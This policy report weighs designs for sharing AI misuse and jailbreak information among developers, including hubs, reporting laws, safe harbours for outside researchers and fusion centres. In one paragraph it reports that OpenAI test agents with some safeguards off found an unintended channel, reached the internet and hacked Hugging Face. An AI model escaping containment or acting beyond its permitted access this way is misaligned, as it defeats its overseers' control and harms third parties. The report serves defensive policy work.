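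Suppose someone uses a chatbot to help attack a water company. The AI company's engineers respond by blocking the method and checking who else has used it, and its lawyers report the attack to the state government. Unless the company also shares the method with other AI companies so they can block it, their models could remain open to the same attack.

The Forum also warns that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond, as the ignored warnings before the Washington air collision showed. It thinks voluntary reporting suits near misses better than compulsory reporting. Its members would have to file the compulsory reports, so they have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow.

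### Access that depends on contributing

An exchange can discourage free riding by giving its warnings only to members who contribute and expelling those who stop. The closed misuse forum XIN did something similar by hiding some posts from accounts that had not posted enough. In the sharing game with six firms, the threat of expulsion worked only if the other firms could tell a free rider from a firm that had found nothing.

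An exchange could test whether its members report the misuse they detect. With members' consent, its staff would occasionally try a known kind of misuse on each company's model and wait for a report. If none came, the company's logs would show whether it had missed the attempt or noticed it without reporting it.

Expulsion also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Suppose ten companies each block a method with probability 0.99. If the others expel one and its chance of blocking the method falls back to 0.9, the chance that at least one company fails rises from just under 10% to about 18%. The remaining members may therefore hesitate to expel anyone, which makes the threat of expulsion less believable.

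A milder penalty would be to withhold less urgent material, such as collections of test attacks and detailed analysis, but keep sending urgent warnings to everyone. In the sharing game, if an expelled firm still received a third of the benefit, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain sharing would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. If it still received two-thirds, it would do as well outside as inside, so the penalty would have no effect.

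A strict contribution rule would also exclude small developers, who may never find anything new but can still act on warnings. At least six of Lantern's members did so in 2025 without sending any signals. Counting feedback as a contribution, such as telling the exchange whether a warning worked, would be fairer. The case for this design is still mostly theoretical, and none of the AI exchanges has announced such a rule.

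### A neutral hub that cannot punish

Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because NASA can't fine them and because a prompt report protects them from a penalty. An equivalent body for AI would receive reports of defeated safeguards and near misses, remove the company's name and share the lessons with other developers. Regulators would agree not to fine a company for an accidental failure that it reported within, say, ten days. The agreement would not cover deliberate conduct, crimes or serious harm.

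Existing laws give some protection to incident reporting. Incident reports under California's and New York's AI laws are exempt from public-records requests. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that this principle has not yet been proven in practice.

But none of these laws sends reports to a neutral body. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the state's AI office to consider passing incident reports to the attorney general. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. Cautious lawyers who know this will keep their reports as short as the law allows.

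A promise not to punish can be kept narrow to limit how much it protects careless companies. The FAA may still record a pilot's violation after waiving the penalty, and regulators could still act against an AI company on evidence from elsewhere. Victims could still sue. The main drawback is that regulators see less, as FAA inspectors found when they couldn't use the airlines' confidential data. Publishing trends without names would restore some of that information.

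More than 50 years of aviation reports are good evidence that people will use a confidential reporting system, but weaker evidence that AI companies would. Pilots are themselves at risk from the problems they report, and AI companies mostly aren't. Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center could plausibly run such a system for AI misuse, since it has handled software flaws for decades and can't fine anyone, but it would need more analysts. The Frontier Model Forum would be less suitable for developers outside it, because they would have to confide in an association of their competitors.

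### Legal clearance in advance

Companies could decide once which kinds of information their engineers may share without asking each time. Engineers might be allowed to share the wording of a jailbreak, the pattern of requests behind a fraud or the address of a malicious server. They would still need a privacy lawyer's approval to share account details, and would send findings about weapons to a specialist. Singapore's COSMIC platform similarly gives banks defined warning signs, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement defines three categories of information for its members.

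The agreement also limits how recipients may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. A company may use a competitor's warning to train its model to refuse harmful requests, but not to improve its product in general. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies comply.

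Contracts can't override export control law, which is probably the biggest legal obstacle to sharing findings about weapons. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that a company that passes on controlled findings risks civil penalties and criminal liability, so saying nothing is safer. Hersman, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI and a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks some of these restrictions may need new legislation.

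A list of approved information will go out of date as people find new kinds of misuse. Companies could review it twice a year and promise engineers an answer within one working day on anything it leaves out.

The evidence suggests legal clearance is useful but much less important than complaints about lawyers imply. Automated Indicator Sharing lost two-thirds of its participants while the 2015 Act fully protected them, and the Act's lapses made little visible difference to companies that already shared.

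### Protections that are ready to install

An engineer who receives a description of a jailbreak still has to reproduce it, try variations, adjust a filter and check that the filter doesn't block ordinary requests. A more useful warning would follow a common format and might contain the original wording, a few hundred rewordings for testing, a detection rule, and an estimate of how many innocent requests the rule would block. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, which Nvidia's alliance proposed in August, would include machine-readable tests and detection rules of this kind.

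Shared image fingerprints are the best precedent for sharing jailbreak defenses between companies, although users can reword a jailbreak much more freely than they can alter a picture. A filter that works on one company's model may also do badly on another's.

Mistakes in shared rules would spread as quickly as protections. If a shared rule wrongly blocked one request in 10,000, a company that answers 100 million requests a day would turn away 10,000 of them, and users who went to a competitor might be blocked by the same rule there. Companies can limit this by first running each new rule for a day only to record what it would have blocked. They should also keep their own filters, so that an attacker who gets past the shared rule at one company doesn't automatically get past it everywhere.

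### What a faster warning is worth

In a hypothetical case, one of six AI companies finds a new misuse method and blocks it the same day. Without an exchange, the other five each need 30 days to find it themselves, for a total of 150 unprotected company-days. A hub that delivers the warning in seven days would cut this to 35, and pre-cleared sharing in three days would cut it to 15.

These totals assume that all companies can block the method as soon as they learn about it. The result changes if engineers need 20 days to build and test a filter, or two days to check a ready-made one.

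| Arrangement | Days until the others know | Company-days if they act at once | Company-days with 20 days of engineering | Company-days with 2 days of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company finds the method alone | 30 | 150 | 250 | No package to check |
| Hub | 7 | 35 | 135 | 45 |
| Pre-cleared sharing | 3 | 15 | 115 | 25 |

When engineering is slow, replacing the hub with pre-cleared sharing saves 20 company-days, while sending a ready-made filter saves 90. Companies that want to protect users faster should therefore check how long their engineers take before attributing delays to their lawyers.

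A hub's membership matters as well as its speed. If one of the five companies stays outside and remains exposed for 30 days, while the other four get the warning in three days and act at once, the total is 4 × 3 + 30 = 42 company-days. That is worse than the slow hub with everyone in it. Misusers could keep using the outsider's model for the full 30 days, however quickly the others reacted. Company-days count all companies equally, though, and a gap in a very capable model does more harm than a gap in a weak one.

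### A channel for outside finders

Academics, hobbyists and paid testers find many jailbreaks before AI companies do. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 channels accepted anonymous reports.

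AI companies' reporting channels cover only their own products, so someone whose jailbreak works on several models has to report it to each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues think the resulting confusion contributes to a poor reporting culture in which many jailbreaks end up on social media. Misuse communities can read them there as easily as the companies can.

FLARE-AI is a form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with six required questions. It produces a machine-readable report that the finder can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT helped develop it. Security researchers tested how easy the prototypes were to use by filing flaws they had already found, but these tests didn't show whether companies would fix flaws sooner.

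Finders also need legal protection, because testing a model's safeguards can break the company's terms of service. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for such protection. Under a safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or ban people who test through their own accounts, harm nobody, keep no one else's data and report promptly. No company can offer this protection for sexual images of children, because possessing them is a crime whatever the reason. Only one of the 12 channels gave finders any guidance on such material.

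Attackers could pretend to be researchers, but they would gain little because the promise wouldn't cover anyone who had used a jailbreak against real victims. The number of reports is a bigger worry, as curl's volunteers found when they received too many AI-written reports of software flaws. Jailbreak reports are easier to screen because a company can require the exact prompt and model version, then have a program rerun the attack several times before a person reads the report.

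### Mandatory reporting as a floor

Companies that prefer silence can ignore every voluntary scheme, so several governments now require them to report the worst incidents.

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Under the code, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office |
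| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's new AI office; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

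Illinois has passed a similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, and it starts in 2027.

The European Commission (2025) distinguishes two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. Article 73 covers AI systems in high-risk uses, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 55 is the duty that matters for AI companies now. The reporting deadlines come from a voluntary code, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives limits of two and five days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report.

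The AI Office can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

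New York's version starts the reporting clock when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The first report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and the developer can amend it later. This largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that short deadlines force companies to report before they understand what went wrong.

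However, the threshold for a report is very high. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A jailbreak that helps fraudsters rob thousands of people would probably never be reported to the state.

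An incident in July 2026 shows the difficulty. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). It probably wouldn't have qualified as a loss of control in New York because no injuries were reported, though it might have qualified on other grounds. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'") (Gao, 2026).

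Even a perfect report to the state wouldn't warn other AI companies. The stated aim of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is to help the government monitor dangerous capabilities. The state's office may pass reports to other government bodies but isn't explicitly told to inform developers. From 2028 it will publish an anonymized yearly summary. California will also publish a yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A jailbreak that circulates on forums usually stops working within about a week, so a yearly summary can help with planning but comes too late to block it.

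Legislators could fix this by telling the offices to send the method, without the company's name, to a sharing hub within a few days. Narayan proposes the more modest step of having states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

Business groups reasonably object to reporting the same incident several times. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 48 federal regulations that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents, to a total of 27 agencies. Some panel participants told GAO that compliance took time away from dealing with incidents. New York and California can each accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own, which would reduce duplicate reporting if the federal government adopted one.

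The offices also need people who can act on what they receive. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that California's emergency office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, conclude that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

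### A published time to protection

The Frontier Model Forum reported in May that its exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures. Outsiders would learn much more from a single well-defined number, such as time to protection. This could be defined as the number of days from the first company's report of a method until another member's model blocks at least 95% of a hidden set of rewordings.

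The definition needs this much detail because vague definitions produce figures that can't be compared. Software repair times of 9, 43 and 87 days all came from reputable sources that counted different things. An independent tester should run the rewordings, and the hub should record when the first report arrived so that no company can choose its own starting date. The tester should also check how many harmless requests the model refuses, because a company could improve its score by refusing nearly everything.

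Publishing the scores of named companies would show attackers which ones to target. The exchange could instead publish the median and slowest times without names, and privately show each member how it compares, as the airlines' data programme does. The slowest time matters more than the median, since misusers need only one model that is still vulnerable.

There is no direct evidence that publishing this number would make anyone faster. But publishing it would take little effort, and without the number nobody can tell whether the other designs work.

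### A classified fusion centre

For the biggest threats, governments know things about weapons programmes that AI companies don't. Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government analysts and company staff with security clearances would combine classified intelligence with what companies see in their models. It would start with biological threats. Companies would supply suspicious patterns and high-risk prompts, but no logs that identify users. Regulators and police couldn't use the data to punish the companies, and a board of government and company representatives would oversee the centre.

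The need is real because someone designing a filter for biological weapons requests has to guess what a serious weapons programme would ask. Trust is also low after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, then agreed to their return on 30 June.

Secrecy would make the centre slow and small. Clearances take a long time and normally go only to US citizens, while AI companies employ people from many countries. Hersman suggests writing less secret versions of each finding for wider use, which would help if officials released them quickly. CISA's experience is discouraging, since it stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024. The centre is therefore poorly suited to ordinary jailbreaks, but it could plausibly help in the few cases where the essential knowledge is secret.

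Others want to use existing agencies. The research institute IAPS proposes in *After Mythos* making the office of the director of national intelligence the government's hub for information on AI risks, working with the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Trump's choice of that director to lead his AI task force in October was a step in this direction. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, argued in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* that a council of government and industry experts would need no new agency or law, because CISA had already brought AI companies into a similar partnership.

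A report from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends designating AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge. Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this designation could give AI companies free security services and tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over who leads. A long fight would hurt companies more than the choice of a mediocre lead agency.

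### Risks of any exchange

A hub that collects working jailbreaks is an attractive target for thieves. It can reduce the damage from a theft by deleting the original wording of each jailbreak once every member has blocked it, and by storing the names of unprotected companies separately. These measures work for models on companies' own servers, but an old jailbreak keeps working on a downloaded model, so records of jailbreaks for downloaded models stay dangerous for much longer.

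Rivals who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or agree to shut out a competitor. The 2014 antitrust statement suggests that properly designed sharing is lawful, and Hersman recommends combining anonymous data inside the hub so that companies never see one another's records. A lawyer should attend the meetings, especially when members discuss refusing particular customers.

More sharing also gives companies a reason to watch their users more closely and keep logs for longer. A mistaken accusation could then make someone lose access to several services at once. Exchanges can avoid most of these problems by sharing methods without identifying people. If a threat is serious enough to justify naming an account, the recipient should investigate for itself, as Lantern requires, and users should be able to appeal.

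Small developers and those who release their models for download are the hardest to include in an exchange. New York's registration duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Frontier Model Forum has six members. Small developers mostly need finished protections, such as filters, which an exchange could share without revealing the attacks they block. Developers of downloadable models can use warnings to improve their next release, but they can't repair the copies people already have. Every new member also makes a leak more likely, so the exchange should send filters widely and raw jailbreaks only to people who need them.

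### The designs ranked by evidence

The designs below are ordered by how much practical experience supports them, from most to least. One near the bottom could still turn out to be the most useful.

| Design | Best evidence | Main weakness in the evidence | Delay it would shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral hub with confidential, non-punitive reports | More than 50 years of aviation reports | Pilots share the danger they report, and AI companies mostly don't | Companies keeping quiet about their own failures |
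| Ready-to-install protections in a common format | Shared fingerprints of abusive and terrorist images | Users can reword a jailbreak more easily than they can disguise an image | Building and testing a filter |
| Channel and safe harbour for outside finders | Decades of software flaw reporting; a survey of 12 AI channels | Nobody has measured whether fixes arrive sooner | Finding the right people to tell |
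| Mandatory incident reporting | Internet companies' compulsory reports of child abuse material, more than 20 million in 2024 | The AI laws are new and send reports to governments | Governments learning of serious harm |
| Standing legal clearance | Banks' legal protections; the 2015 Act | Participation in the US government's exchange fell despite full protection | Approval of each warning |
| Access tied to contribution | Economic models; posting rules on a criminal forum | No results from an exchange among AI companies | Waiting for free riders to share |
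| Published time to protection | Software repair statistics | No evidence that publishing the figure speeds anyone up | Slow installation that outsiders can't see |
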